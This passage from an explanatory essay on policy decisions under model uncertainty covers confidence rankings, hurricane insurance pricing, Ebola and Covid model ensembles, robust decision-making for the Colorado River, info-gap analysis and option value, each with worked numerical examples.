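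Hill illustrates the point with an urn containing one million balls. The governor knows that at least 990,000 are blue and the rest are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are red. A small bet pays $10,000 if someone draws a blue ball and costs $1 million if the ball is red. If the advisers are right, the bet is worth at least $9,989.90 on average. If the governor relies only on what is certain, the chance of red could be as high as 1 per cent, and the bet could lose $100 on average. A large bet multiplies the payoff and the loss by a thousand. It seems reasonable to trust the advisers and take the small bet, but to ignore their estimate and refuse the large one.

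If the governor values money in proportion to its amount, neither expected value nor the worst-case rule with a fixed set of probabilities allows this pair of choices. Under either rule, multiplying the gain and the loss by a thousand multiplies the bet's score by a thousand, so both bets are worth taking or neither is. Hill also shows that the smooth ambiguity model can't reproduce some closely related choices.

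Hill's solution is to let the set of probabilities grow with the stakes. The decision-maker's beliefs are represented by a confidence ranking, a series of sets in which each lies inside the next. The decision-maker has little confidence in the precise claims that a small set supports, such as "at most ten balls are red", but can be more confident in the vaguer claims that a larger set supports, such as "at most 10,000 balls are red". A cautiousness coefficient assigns a set to each level of stakes, representing how much confidence the decision-maker demands before acting on a belief.

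Climate scientists already report their conclusions in a form that suits this approach. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 findings on climate sensitivity, which gave a best estimate of 3 degrees. The panel had high confidence that sensitivity was virtually certain to be above 1.5 degrees, but only medium confidence that it was very likely to be below 5. A government that required high confidence could therefore rely on the lower limit but would have to plan for the possibility that sensitivity exceeds 5 degrees.

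Hill's proposal does not fix a rule for choosing once the decision-maker has found the right set. He studies the worst-case rule in detail and measures stakes by the worst consequence an option could have, but he presents each as one choice among several.

### Pricing insurance against hurricanes

In 2016, scientists at an insurance company asked a group of philosophers to help price hurricane cover. In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (2021), Roussos, Bradley and Frigg adapted Hill's approach to the problem.

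Insurers buy forecasts from specialist firms such as Risk Management Solutions, which uses 13 models of Atlantic hurricanes, some of them incompatible. Hurricanes were relatively rare in the 1970s and 1980s. One group of models is based on the idea that this lull was part of a natural cycle and could return. Another is based on the idea that particles in the air, mostly from volcanoes, cooled the sea, and it forecasts more hurricanes in future. The firm averages the 13 results, weighting each model by how well it predicts past five-year periods from earlier data.

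Roussos and colleagues think averaging hurricane models is unreliable. The main database contains only about 300 storms that struck the American Atlantic coast, about a third of them major hurricanes. Insurers have at most 120 years of usable data, yet British regulators require them to plan so that they would go bankrupt no more than once in 200 years. Statisticians also disagree about how to score forecasts. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2022), in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give the example of three weather services that put the chance of rain at 30, 50 and 80 per cent. If it rains, the third did best, but there are many rules for how much better its score should be, and they lead to different weights.

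Some insurers respond to these doubts by raising the average, but they have no principled way to choose how much to raise it. An underwriter who sees only the average also can't tell whether the models nearly agreed or differed widely.

To show how their alternative works, Roussos and colleagues use invented forecasts from ten models. An insurer is selling its first and only contract, which pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. It has to hold $100,000 in reserve, at a cost of 5 per cent a year. If p is the probability of a hurricane, the lowest price that covers its expected costs is

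$5,000 + p × $100,000.

The ten models give probabilities between 0.61 and 0.92 per cent. Their weighted average is 0.72 per cent, which gives a price of $5,720. Doubling the probability for safety raises the price to $6,440.

Under the confidence approach, the insurer starts with the best-scoring model, which gives 0.70 per cent. It then adds the other models in order of score, widening the interval whenever a new forecast falls outside it. This produces ten nested intervals, which the insurer sorts into low, medium and high confidence.

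The insurer at first plans to start the high level at the eighth interval. But the eighth model was designed for a different region, and the scientists don't want an important decision to depend on it, so the insurer moves the eighth interval down to the medium level. The low level now contains the first four intervals, the medium level the next four and the high level the last two.

Next, the insurer rates the stakes on a scale from 0 to 1. It chooses 0.75 because the contract is its whole business and a hurricane could ruin it, but nobody's life depends on the decision. Its rules require low confidence for stakes below 0.6, medium confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 and high confidence above 0.9, so this contract requires medium confidence.

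The insurer treats all the intervals within a confidence level as equally trustworthy and uses the narrowest. It then applies the worst-case rule, which for an insurer means using the highest probability in the interval. The table shows the result for medium confidence and the results the same formula would give for the other levels.

| Confidence required | Narrowest interval | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
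| Low | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Medium | 0.68% to 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High | 0.61% to 0.91% | $5,910 |

The insurer charges at least $5,760, which is 0.7 per cent more than the price based on the average and 10.5 per cent less than the price based on the doubled probability. These differences look small because of the cost of capital. If the insurer spread the same reserve among 20 contracts, the minimum price per contract would be $970 with the average, $1,690 with the doubled probability and $1,010 with the confidence approach.

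That second comparison keeps the stakes at 0.75, which may be too low. If all 20 houses were in Fort Lauderdale, one hurricane could trigger every payment, and the insurer would owe 20 times its reserve. If that raised the stakes above 0.9, the insurer would need high confidence, and the price would be $1,160. The approach can account for this only if somebody assesses the stakes of the contracts together.

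These figures are invented, so they illustrate the method but don't show that it would make insurers more money. The method's main advantage over doubling is consistency. Roussos and colleagues suggest that shareholders could decide how cautious the company should be, senior managers could set the scale of stakes, and scientists could construct the intervals. In government, ministers and scientists could divide the work similarly, so scientists would not have to exaggerate a probability to make a policy more cautious.

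### How to construct the sets

The insurer still uses the scores that Roussos and colleagues criticise, but only to rank the models, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. If the insurer trusts the scores to identify the best model but not to rank the rest, it can add the others in order of how close their forecasts are to the best model's. This gives the same intervals in the example. If no single model stands out, the insurer may be able to start from an average of them all.

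Near-copies can still distort the result if the insurer defines confidence by counting models. If three exact copies of the best model join the list, the first four models are identical. The medium level then begins with an interval of only 0.70 to 0.71 per cent, and the price falls from $5,760 to $5,710. The copies make the insurer less cautious without adding evidence. The insurer could prevent this by basing confidence levels on how much independent evidence supports each interval.

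Missing models are harder to deal with. The climate scientist David Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that the climate models of the time could establish only a range of outcomes that nobody should dismiss, and that further research would probably widen it. Roussos and colleagues accept that even the full range of forecasts then deserves only low confidence. A decision-maker who needs high confidence has to use a wider range, with little to indicate how wide. In the extreme, the range for the probability of a hurricane would run from 0 to 100 per cent. The minimum price under the worst-case rule would then be $105,000 for a contract that pays $100,000, and nobody would buy it.

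Bradley (2025), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, argues that most theories of decision-making under ambiguity give insurers only part of what they need. These theories take the size of the set as given, but a reasonable decision depends on working out how large it should be. The confidence approach offers a way to do this, though its answer still depends on how people judge the evidence, the stakes and their own caution.

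### Whether scaling confidence prevents paralysis

Roussos and colleagues present their approach as a balance between caution and "complete decision-paralysis". Whether it achieves this balance in the example with three options and three models depends on the rule the regulator uses within the chosen set of models. Suppose the regulator ranks model B as the best supported, followed by A and then C. It uses only B when the stakes are low, A and B when they are moderate, and all three when they are high.

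| Rule within the set | Low stakes: {B} | Moderate stakes: {A, B} | High stakes: {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | M | M | S |
| Minimax regret | M | M | M |
| Average with equal weights | M | M | M |
| Unanimity with inertia | M | N | N |

Under the worst-case rule, the regulator takes the moderate measure at low and moderate stakes and the strict one at high stakes, as most people would expect of precaution. Under unanimity with inertia, the regulator acts only when the stakes are low, because neither measure has unanimous support once the set includes model A.

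Scaling confidence to the stakes can make a unanimity rule worse. Higher stakes call for a larger set of models, and a larger set is less likely to agree unanimously, so the regulator becomes less likely to act as the possible damage increases. The approach prevents inaction only if the decision rule can choose between options when the models in the set disagree.

The order in which models enter the sets also matters. If C, rather than A, joined B at moderate stakes, the regulator would take the strict measure under the worst-case rule. Even the unanimity rule would then support taking one of the measures. An official who wanted to avoid regulation would have reason to argue that A deserves more confidence than C.

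Finally, the regulator has to assess the stakes before it knows which models to use. If it looked only at model B, the largest loss in the table would be 60, and it might conclude that the stakes were low and never consult model C, which forecasts a loss of 200 from doing nothing. To avoid this, the regulator should judge the stakes by the worst consequence that any plausible model forecasts, including the models it trusts least.

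## Choosing options that are acceptable under every model

Weights and confidence rankings are hard to defend when there is little evidence for them. A regulator can sometimes do without them, because the same action may be best under models with different forecasts. Suppose one model forecasts 1,000 illnesses without a ban and 400 with one, while another forecasts 50,000 and 10,000. The forecasts differ by a factor of at least 25, but if the ban costs little, it is the better choice under both models. If no option is best under every model, the regulator can look for a robust option, meaning one that meets a stated standard under all, or nearly all, plausible models.

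### Measures against Ebola

During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, researchers published dozens of models with very different forecasts of the number of cases, and critics questioned whether the models were useful. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) examined whether the disagreement affected the choice of control measures. They rewrote 37 models in the same software and started each with ten infectious people in a population of 10,000. Each model divides the population into groups, such as the susceptible, the infectious and the recovered, and calculates how people move between them. Without control measures, the forecasts ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases.

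The researchers then compared five measures, assuming that each would change the quantity it targets by 30 per cent. Reducing transmission at funerals, where mourners can catch the virus from the body, was the best measure in 22 models. Reducing transmission in the community was best in ten models, reducing the share of patients who die was best in three, and reducing transmission in hospitals was best in two. Sending more patients to hospital was never best. A regulator who wants a measure that does well in nearly every model might prefer reducing community transmission, which was among the top two measures in 33 models, compared with 29 for funerals.

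Li and colleagues also calculated how much it would help to know which model was right before choosing a measure. With the models weighted equally, they found that this knowledge would reduce the expected number of cases by 11 per cent. Knowing only which type of structure was right would reduce it by 9 per cent. Knowing only the rough size of the outbreak, which the public argument had been about, would reduce it by about 1 per cent, because size hardly affected the choice of measure.

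The agreement among 22 models on safer funerals is weaker evidence than it appears. Seventeen of the models did not represent hospitals or funerals separately, and another five represented hospitals but not funerals. To simulate safer funerals in these models, the researchers reduced overall transmission by an amount based on averages from the eight models that represented both. The funeral measure then ranked best in all 17 of the simplest models and four of the five with hospitals, but in only one of the 15 models that represented funerals explicitly. The 17 models in effect used the same estimate of how much funerals matter, so their agreement provides little more evidence than one model's result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these choices may have hampered a fair comparison.

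The broader finding, that funeral and community measures usually beat the hospital ones, holds up better and is easier to use, since a government can do both. But the 30 per cent assumption ignores cost and difficulty. If officials could halve community transmission while the other measures still achieved only 30 per cent, doing so would be best in 32 of the 37 models. A follow-up by Li, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, found that when budgets are tight, uncertainty about what the measures can achieve in practice matters as much as uncertainty about the disease.

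### Reopening workplaces during Covid-19

*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison, made while a decision was still open. The team asked 16 research groups, with 17 models, to forecast the effects of four ways of reopening non-essential workplaces in a typical American county of about 100,000 people over the six months from 15 May 2020. The table gives medians from the combined forecasts, which weighted each group equally.

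| Option | Infections compared with opening at once | Days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for six months | 82% fewer | 184 |
| Open when new cases fall to 5% of their peak | 66% fewer | 129 |
| Open two weeks after the peak | 46% fewer | 96 |
| Open at once | (48,100 infections) | 0 |

The models' estimates of infections from opening at once varied widely, but it led to the most infections in every model. The combined forecasts put the four options in the same order for infections, deaths, peak hospital admissions and the chance of a new outbreak. Shea and colleagues had not expected this consistency, because little was known about how well closures worked. It seems less surprising given that the options differ mainly in how long workplaces stay closed. In almost any model where people infect each other at work, a longer closure will mean fewer infections.

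The agreement did not settle what the county should do, because ranking the options by days closed reversed the order. Shea and colleagues had hoped that waiting for cases to fall to 5 per cent of the peak would protect health almost as well as staying closed, but it did not. Someone still had to make a value judgment about how many prevented infections would justify 55 more days of closure.

Some of the apparent disagreement between the groups was only a difference in definitions. In the first round of forecasts, they counted the days of closure from different starting dates, so they disagreed even about how long workplaces would be closed under the six-month option. After the groups held a discussion with an independent facilitator, their second-round figures for that option were identical. The discussion also showed that one of the original options, opening when cases fell to 1 per cent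 of the peak, was useless, because in several models cases never fell that far.

The final forecasts were due on 12 July, eight weeks after the imaginary county might have reopened. Shea and colleagues suggest that a government in a hurry could make an interim decision based on the first round. They also checked the forecasts against 84 similar counties that had stayed closed, where the median number of deaths was 48, compared with a forecast of 73. This is some evidence that the combined forecast had roughly the right scale, but it cannot confirm the ranking of the options, because all 84 counties had chosen the same one.

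### Letting the models vote

If the models rank the options differently, a regulator could treat each model's ranking as a ballot. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* applies four election rules to the 37 Ebola models and to four models of foot-and-mouth disease. Each rule selected the same measure as averaging the forecasts did. Voting has the advantage of not assuming that different models' forecasts are on comparable scales.

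In the example with three options and three models, each option ranks first under one model, so counting first places gives a tie. A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. The moderate measure (M) gets four points, the strict measure (S) three and doing nothing (N) two. The Coombs method removes the option with the most last places, which is N, and M then wins because it ranks above S under two of the three models.

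Both rules choose the moderate measure, but they ignore the size of the losses. M would still win if model C forecast a loss of 10,000 from M instead of 100, as long as N remained worse. Anyone who can publish more models can also skew the vote. In the tests, the Coombs method was the least sensitive to extra models that favoured a single measure.

### A ceiling on losses

The regulator can set a maximum acceptable loss and keep every option that stays within it under all the models, rather than ranking the options.

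| Loss ceiling | Options within it under models A, B and C |
|---|---|
| 40 | none |
| 60 | S |
| 100 | M and S |
| 200 | N, M and S |

A ceiling of 60 leaves only the strict measure. A ceiling of 100 also leaves the moderate measure, so the regulator can choose between them on other grounds, such as their cost if the hazard is harmless. Using a ceiling is more flexible than the worst-case rule, which always selects the strict measure here. It also requires no weights, although the regulator still has to decide which models are plausible and how much loss is acceptable.

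No option meets a ceiling of 40, because even the best one loses 60 under model C. If the regulator therefore takes no measure, an excessively strict standard has again led to paralysis. The result is also perverse, because doing nothing loses 200 under model C and so fails the same test by a wider margin than either measure.

The regulator could raise the ceiling until some option passes. The strict measure would pass first, at 60, so this is the same as applying the worst-case rule. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the ceiling at 40 but require options to meet it under only two of the three models. Only the moderate measure would then pass, with losses of 20 and 30 under models A and B. A ceiling of 40 on regret, rather than on loss, would also leave only the moderate measure, and would not demand a result that no option could deliver. Because these changes lead to different measures,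 the regulator should choose one before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise an official can pick whichever change lets a favourite option pass.

### Robust decision-making

Analysts at the American research organisation RAND developed robust decision-making, a systematic way to search for such options. Its users first list the options, the uncertain assumptions and a standard of success. They then test every option under many combinations of models and assumptions, often thousands, without saying how probable each combination is. Next they look for conditions that the failures share, such as a long drought together with rapid population growth. They use these findings to design better options, which they also test.

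The redesign step distinguishes this method from the rules in earlier sections, which all select from a fixed list. Suppose the regulator in the example sets a ceiling of 60 on harm. The moderate measure fails only under model C, where it leaves harm of 80. The analysts find that most of this harm comes from one use of the hazardous product that the moderate measure still permits, so they propose a revised measure (R) that also bans that use. R costs 28 instead of 20, and it leaves harm of 7 under model B and 30 under model C.

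| Option | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| M: moderate measure | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| R: revised measure | 28 | 35 | 58 |
| S: strict measure | 50 | 55 | 60 |

R meets the ceiling under every model. It also beats the strict measure under every model, so even the unanimity rule now eliminates S. Originally, the worst-case rule selected S, while minimax regret and an equal-weight average selected M. All three now select R, so the regulator no longer has to decide which rule is right. Such an option will not always exist, but looking for one may be a better use of time than arguing further about the models.

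Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021) took the same step on a larger scale in *Reopening California*, testing 78 Covid-19 reopening strategies against a wide range of uncertainties. Some plans that seemed sensible led to both unnecessary deaths and unnecessary days of restrictions. Strategies that changed the permitted level of cases over time could do better than those that fixed it at the start.

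Few options succeed in all of several thousand runs, so analysts often report the share of runs in which each option succeeds. That share depends on which runs they include. If they sample dry futures twice as densely as wet ones, an option that copes well with drought will look more robust, much as if they had given drought a higher probability. Thousands of runs may also come from a single simulation with different settings, in which case they all share its structural errors.

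### The Colorado River

The best-known application is to the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in the south-western United States and is shared with Mexico. The seven states that depend on it divided its water in a 1922 compact, based on an unusually wet period. According to Colorado Politics' *New federal plan sets short-term rules for Colorado River management* (2026), the compact assumed at least 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), and the river's flow has been declining for more than 25 years.

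The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the dams, published a study of the basin with the seven states in 2012, and RAND analysts applied robust decision-making to it. They projected the river's flow from the historical record, from tree rings that preserve traces of older droughts, and from climate models. Under the existing rules, Lake Mead, one of the two main reservoirs, tended to fall too low if the flow averaged less than about 15 million acre-feet a year and the river also had an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The twentieth-century average was roughly 15 million, so even a small decline could put the reservoir in danger if such a drought also occurred. Packages of measures such as conservation and water reuse reduced the number of futures in which the reservoir fell too low but did not eliminate them.

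The Colorado River's main operating rules, adopted in 2007, expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation formally began work on their replacements in June 2023, and its analysts again tested possible rules against many futures. Its *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* reports that the analysts developed and evaluated six alternatives over two and a half years, but that the parties reached no consensus on long-term operations. The states also missed a federal deadline in February 2026.

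On 21 August 2026 the Department of the Interior imposed its own framework, which runs until 2036 and sets limits within which the department will issue detailed rules, normally every two years. Annual releases from Lake Powell, the reservoir upstream of Lake Mead, can range from 5 to 12 million acre-feet, and the department can cut supplies to the three Lower Basin states by up to 3 million. According to National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026), the rules for 2027 and 2028 reduce Arizona's allocation by 27.1 per cent, Nevada's by 16.7 per cent and California's by 10 per cent. Nevada and two of its water agencies sued on 24 August, claiming among other things that the department had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives.

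The analysis therefore did not bring the states to an agreement. It may have helped in smaller ways. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) claims that the new rules draw on proposals from both basins and from tribes. But the states mainly disagree about who should use less water. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) describes an increasingly bitter dispute in which Arizona, after bearing the brunt of recent cuts, was expected to argue in court that the Upper Basin states are not letting enough water flow downstream. The four Upper Basin states face only voluntary conservation targets under the federal plan.

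Testing rules against thousands of futures can show which rules keep the reservoirs full enough, but a rule that succeeds in every future may still be unacceptable to the state that gives up the water. The analysts could treat each state's losses as a separate standard. But with so little water, there may be no rule that meets all seven standards, and the deadlock would resemble the one with a ceiling of 40. Here the old rules were about to expire and the federal government could act alone, so the lack of agreement did not prevent a decision. Frequent revision has a drawback, though. Colorado's lead negotiator, Becky Mitchell, said that negotiating every two years "would be incredibly difficult".

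### How wrong an estimate can be

Sometimes the regulator has a best estimate with no serious alternative, but little idea how far to trust it. Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures how wrong the estimate can be before an option stops meeting a requirement. In *Managing Uncertainty in Decision Making for Conservation Biology*, Ben-Haim (2023) calls the aim "satisficing", which means satisfying a critical requirement rather than seeking the best possible result.

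Let ĥ be the estimate of some quantity, such as the harm that remains after a measure, and let h be its true value. For any number α, the horizon of uncertainty, the analyst considers every value of h that differs from the estimate by no more than the fraction α:

|h − ĥ| / ĥ ≤ α.

The robustness of option q, given a ceiling c on losses, is the largest horizon at which the option still cannot exceed the ceiling:

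α̂(q, c) = the largest α such that the loss from q is at most c for every h within the horizon.

Suppose the regulator in the example starts from model B. Its estimates of the remaining harm are 60 for doing nothing (N), 10 for the moderate measure (M), which costs 20, and 5 for the strict measure (S), which costs 50. If the true harm exceeds each estimate by a fraction α, the losses are 60(1 + α) for N, 20 + 10(1 + α) for M and 50 + 5(1 + α) for S. Setting each loss equal to the ceiling and solving for α gives the robustness of that option.

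| Loss ceiling | N | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | fails at the estimate | 0 | fails at the estimate |
| 70 | 0.17 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 7 | 9 |

With a ceiling of 70, the moderate measure has a robustness of 4, so it remains acceptable even if the harm is five times the estimate. The two measures are equally robust at a ceiling of 80, and the strict measure is more robust at 100. With a ceiling of 30, the lowest loss that model B forecasts for any option, the moderate measure has a robustness of zero, because any underestimate of the harm would push the loss above the ceiling.

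These are examples of general results that Ben-Haim (2016) presents as theorems in *Model-Based Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*. Demanding requirements leave little room for error, and requiring optimal performance leaves none. The ranking of the options can also change with the requirement. *Making robust decisions for conservation with restricted money and knowledge* reports the same effect for anti-poaching spending to protect the Sumatran tiger, where the most robust strategy depended on the level of performance that managers would accept, as well as on the budget and the time horizon.

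### The Sumatran rhinoceros

The method's best-known conservation case began with Maguire, Seal and Brussard (1987), who used decision analysis in *Managing critically endangered species* to compare ways of saving the Sumatran rhinoceros, including moving animals to other sites, creating a new reserve and breeding rhinos in captivity. They relied on experts' estimates of dangers such as poaching and habitat loss. Captive breeding had the highest expected utility, and the authorities adopted it. Sprenger calls the consequences disastrous and points out that a small captive population is especially vulnerable to chance runs of deaths or failed births.

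Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management*, reanalysed the decision with info-gap methods. According to Sprenger, captive breeding remained the best option only if the estimates were nearly right, and a new reserve was safer if the errors were larger. The table in his article does not fully explain this result, because it gives a new reserve the same utility as moving the animals under each danger, and so gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

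The case illustrates well how the option with the highest expected value can be fragile, but it is weak evidence that info-gap analysis leads to better decisions. Regan and colleagues did their reanalysis about 18 years after the original study. Nobody tried the reserve instead, so it might have failed too.

The applied mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method searches only near the first estimate. If that estimate is badly wrong, the option that tolerates the largest error around it may do poorly under the true conditions. In the three-model example, with a ceiling of 70, an analysis that starts from model B selects the moderate measure. Under model C, however, the harm left by the moderate measure is eight times model B's estimate, while the harm left by the strict measure is only twice the estimate. The moderate measure therefore loses 100, which exceeds the ceiling, and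 the strict measure loses 60. The analysis selected the wrong measure because it assumed that the harm could be underestimated by the same proportion under every option, when the proportion between the two models' estimates differs by option.

The objection is serious when structurally different models exist, since the regulator could have tested the options against model C. It matters less when the regulator has one well-tested model with uncertain parameters. The analyst can also repeat the calculation from several starting estimates, though this loses some of the simplicity that makes the method attractive.

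### A remedy when one forecast misses the target

In *Economic policy when models disagree*, Barrieu and Sinclair Desgagné (2009) propose that policymakers first set a target. If any model forecasts that current policy will miss it, policymakers then look for a remedy that is acceptable under all the models. This rule requires neither weights for the models nor an initial best estimate.

To choose how strong the remedy should be, they compare two amounts. One is the price that policymakers would jointly pay to escape the present set of forecasts. The other is the value they place on the forecasts that would follow the remedy. The rule selects a remedy for which

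value of the forecasts after the remedy = price of escaping the forecasts before it.

Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné prove that a rule must satisfy an equation of this form if it always remedies a missed target and treats equally good sets of forecasts alike.

Suppose the target in the three-option example is a loss of no more than 100, and a forecast's score is 100 minus the loss. Doing nothing scores 100, 40 and −100 under the three models, so model C's forecast is enough to start the search. Suppose also that policymakers value a remedy by its lowest score, which is 0 for the moderate measure and 40 for the strict one, and that they can choose any strength in between, with losses changing in proportion. If they would give up 20 to escape the present forecasts, they choose a measure halfway between the two, with losses of 35, 42.5 and 80. If they would give up 40, they choose the strict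 measure, and if they would give up more than 40, no remedy in this range satisfies the equation.

The proposal avoids the delay that a unanimity rule causes, because one alarming model is enough to start the search even if the others are reassuring. Much then depends on the price, which Barrieu and Sinclair Desgagné suggest asking policymakers for or inferring from past decisions. But people who think model C is far-fetched will offer less to escape its forecast, and Barrieu and Sinclair Desgagné accept that the price can reflect beliefs about which forecasts to trust. Judgements about probability may therefore re-enter the decision through the price, where they are harder to inspect than in a list of weights.

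Requiring a remedy to be acceptable under every model also means that any one model can rule it out. Suppose a fourth model forecasts losses of 120 from the moderate measure and 110 from the strict one, because either would damage an important industry. Both measures now miss the target under at least one model, and so does doing nothing. Barrieu and Sinclair Desgagné show that, under certain conditions, adding models shrinks the set of suitable policies. They count this as an advantage because it keeps policies simple, but it can also leave no suitable policy at all. They also warn that interested parties might manipulate the choice of models. Even if a company could no longer block the search for a remedy by publishing a reassuring model of the hazard, it could try to block the remedy itself by publishing a model that forecasts large losses from it.

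## Acting in steps while the models are tested

Most of the rules described so far are for making a single, final choice, but a regulator can often wait for better evidence, or take a modest measure now and strengthen it later. Whether waiting is sensible depends on how much the evidence could improve the choice and how much harm happens before it arrives.

### What it is worth to know the right model

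In the example with three options and three models, the moderate measure (M) has the lowest average loss, 50, when the models are weighted equally. If the regulator could learn which model is right before choosing, it would do nothing (N) under model A, take M under model B and take the strict measure (S) under model C, with losses of 0, 30 and 60. The average loss would fall to 30, so the information is worth at most 20. If the expense of getting it and the losses from delay total more than 20, the regulator should choose without it.

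Partial answers are worth less than a full one. Learning only whether model C is right would be worth 13.3, because the regulator would take S if it is and M if it isn't. Learning only whether B is right would be worth 3.3, because ruling B out still leaves one model that forecasts no harm and another that forecasts a great deal. If the regulator can fund only one study, it should test C.

Research takes time, though. Suppose waiting for the answer adds a loss of 10 under model B and 60 under model C, because the harm continues. Waiting then adds an average loss of 23.3, which is more than the information is worth. The regulator could also adopt M now and move to S if model C proves right. Suppose the total loss under C is then 75, compared with 60 from adopting S at the start. The loss is higher because some harm occurs before the switch and the regulator pays for some of the work twice.

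| Course | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take M for good | 20 | 30 | 100 | 50 |
| Take S for good | 50 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| Wait, then take the best option | 0 | 40 | 120 | 53.3 |
| Take M now, move to S if C is right | 20 | 30 | 75 | 41.7 |

Acting in steps has the lowest average loss. It also has the smallest maximum regret, 20, so the case for it does not depend on weighting the models equally. A regulator that follows the worst-case rule would still take S immediately, because its worst-case loss is 60, compared with 75 for acting in steps.

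The comparison assumes that research identifies the right model with certainty, has no drawback except the delay, and works just as well once M is in force. It also assumes that the regulator can't recover the 20 it spends on M if model A turns out to be right. The first assumption matters more for waiting than for acting in steps. If the research fails, a regulator that has adopted M keeps it, with an average loss of 50. A regulator that waited has already suffered the extra harm and still doesn't know which model is right. Its best choice is then M, with an average loss of 73.3.

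Waiting can still be the best course. With equal weights, it is better than acting in steps if the delay adds less than 35 in total to the losses under models B and C. Waiting is also best if the regulator has good reason to expect no harm. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 on A, B and C, waiting has an average loss of 12, compared with 19 for never acting and about 24 for acting in steps.

### Option value

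Waiting is most valuable when one option cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, analysed whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards.

Suppose clearing a forest for farming yields 50 now and 50 later. Keeping it yields 10 now and either 150 or 10 later, with equal probability, depending on whether the forest contains something valuable. Clearing it now is worth 100 and keeping it for good is worth 90 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour clearing. But the owner can keep the forest for now, find out what it contains, and clear it later for 50 if it contains nothing valuable. That is worth 10 plus the average of 150 and 50, or 110.

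Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two measures of this gain that economists often confuse. One is the value of learning to someone who has kept the forest. Here it is 20, because learning raises the value of keeping the forest from 90 to 110. The other is the net gain from keeping the forest instead of clearing it, which is 10.

Both depend on the owner being able to learn and to act on the result. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing a decision gains nothing if no information will arrive, and that the information is worthless to someone who has already given up the choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise warns that delay gains nothing if further study can't resolve the ignorance. A minister who wants to wait for the models to converge should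 therefore be able to say which study will distinguish between them and when its results are due.

Option value favours the course that is easier to reverse, which may be acting rather than waiting. The owner in the forest example protects the forest by waiting, but a regulator that waits to control a long-lived pollutant lets it accumulate and may lose the chance to prevent the damage.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

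Spending on prevention can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that a power company can't get its money back after installing equipment to clean its emissions. This gives a government a reason to wait, while permanent environmental damage gives it a reason to act early.

In Pindyck's simplest model, the yearly social cost of each unit of a pollutant drifts unpredictably, and the government can stop all further emissions by paying a cost it can never recover. Standard cost-benefit analysis would adopt the policy when the social cost reaches a certain level. Allowing for uncertainty multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1). If the social cost has no upward or downward trend,

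γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

where r is the discount rate and σ measures how much the social cost varies from year to year. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and σ at 20 per cent, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the pollutant is twice as costly as the standard analysis requires. If σ is only 10 per cent, the multiplier is about 1.4.

The policy in the model is permanent, stops emissions entirely and has costs that cannot be recovered, and these figures depend heavily on those features. A government has less to gain by waiting if it can start with a small measure or repeal one that proves unnecessary. In this version of the model, damage also rises in proportion to the amount of pollutant, with no threshold beyond which it suddenly becomes much worse.

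When both kinds of irreversibility are present, theory gives no general answer. Pindyck cites work by the economist Charles Kolstad on a pollutant that never disperses. In that work, faster learning is a reason to emit less at first if the costs of control are recoverable. If some of them are not, uncertainty could raise or lower early emissions. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility often has the larger effect, and re-examines that result for cases with an avoidable tipping point. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) explains that even when only the damage is irreversible, whether the prospect of learning should make people more careful today depends on their attitudes to risk.

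*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes from a simplified climate model that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Acting early is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be close.

Option value can also be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this effect mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

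### When evidence arrives after control has become costly

In 1980, the British writer David Collingridge described a related problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In the three-option example, the plan to start with M is valuable only because switching to S later limits the loss under model C to 75. If firms build too much around the product uses that M still permits, a late switch could bring the total loss to 100. Switching would then gain nothing, even with perfect evidence for model C.

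Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can change cheaply, introducing them gradually and arranging to learn quickly. The same advice applies to precautions. If M required every factory to buy equipment that lasts thirty years and is useless under S, switching to S later would be harder. A slightly worse first step could be preferable if it kept the second step cheap.

### Deliberate experiments

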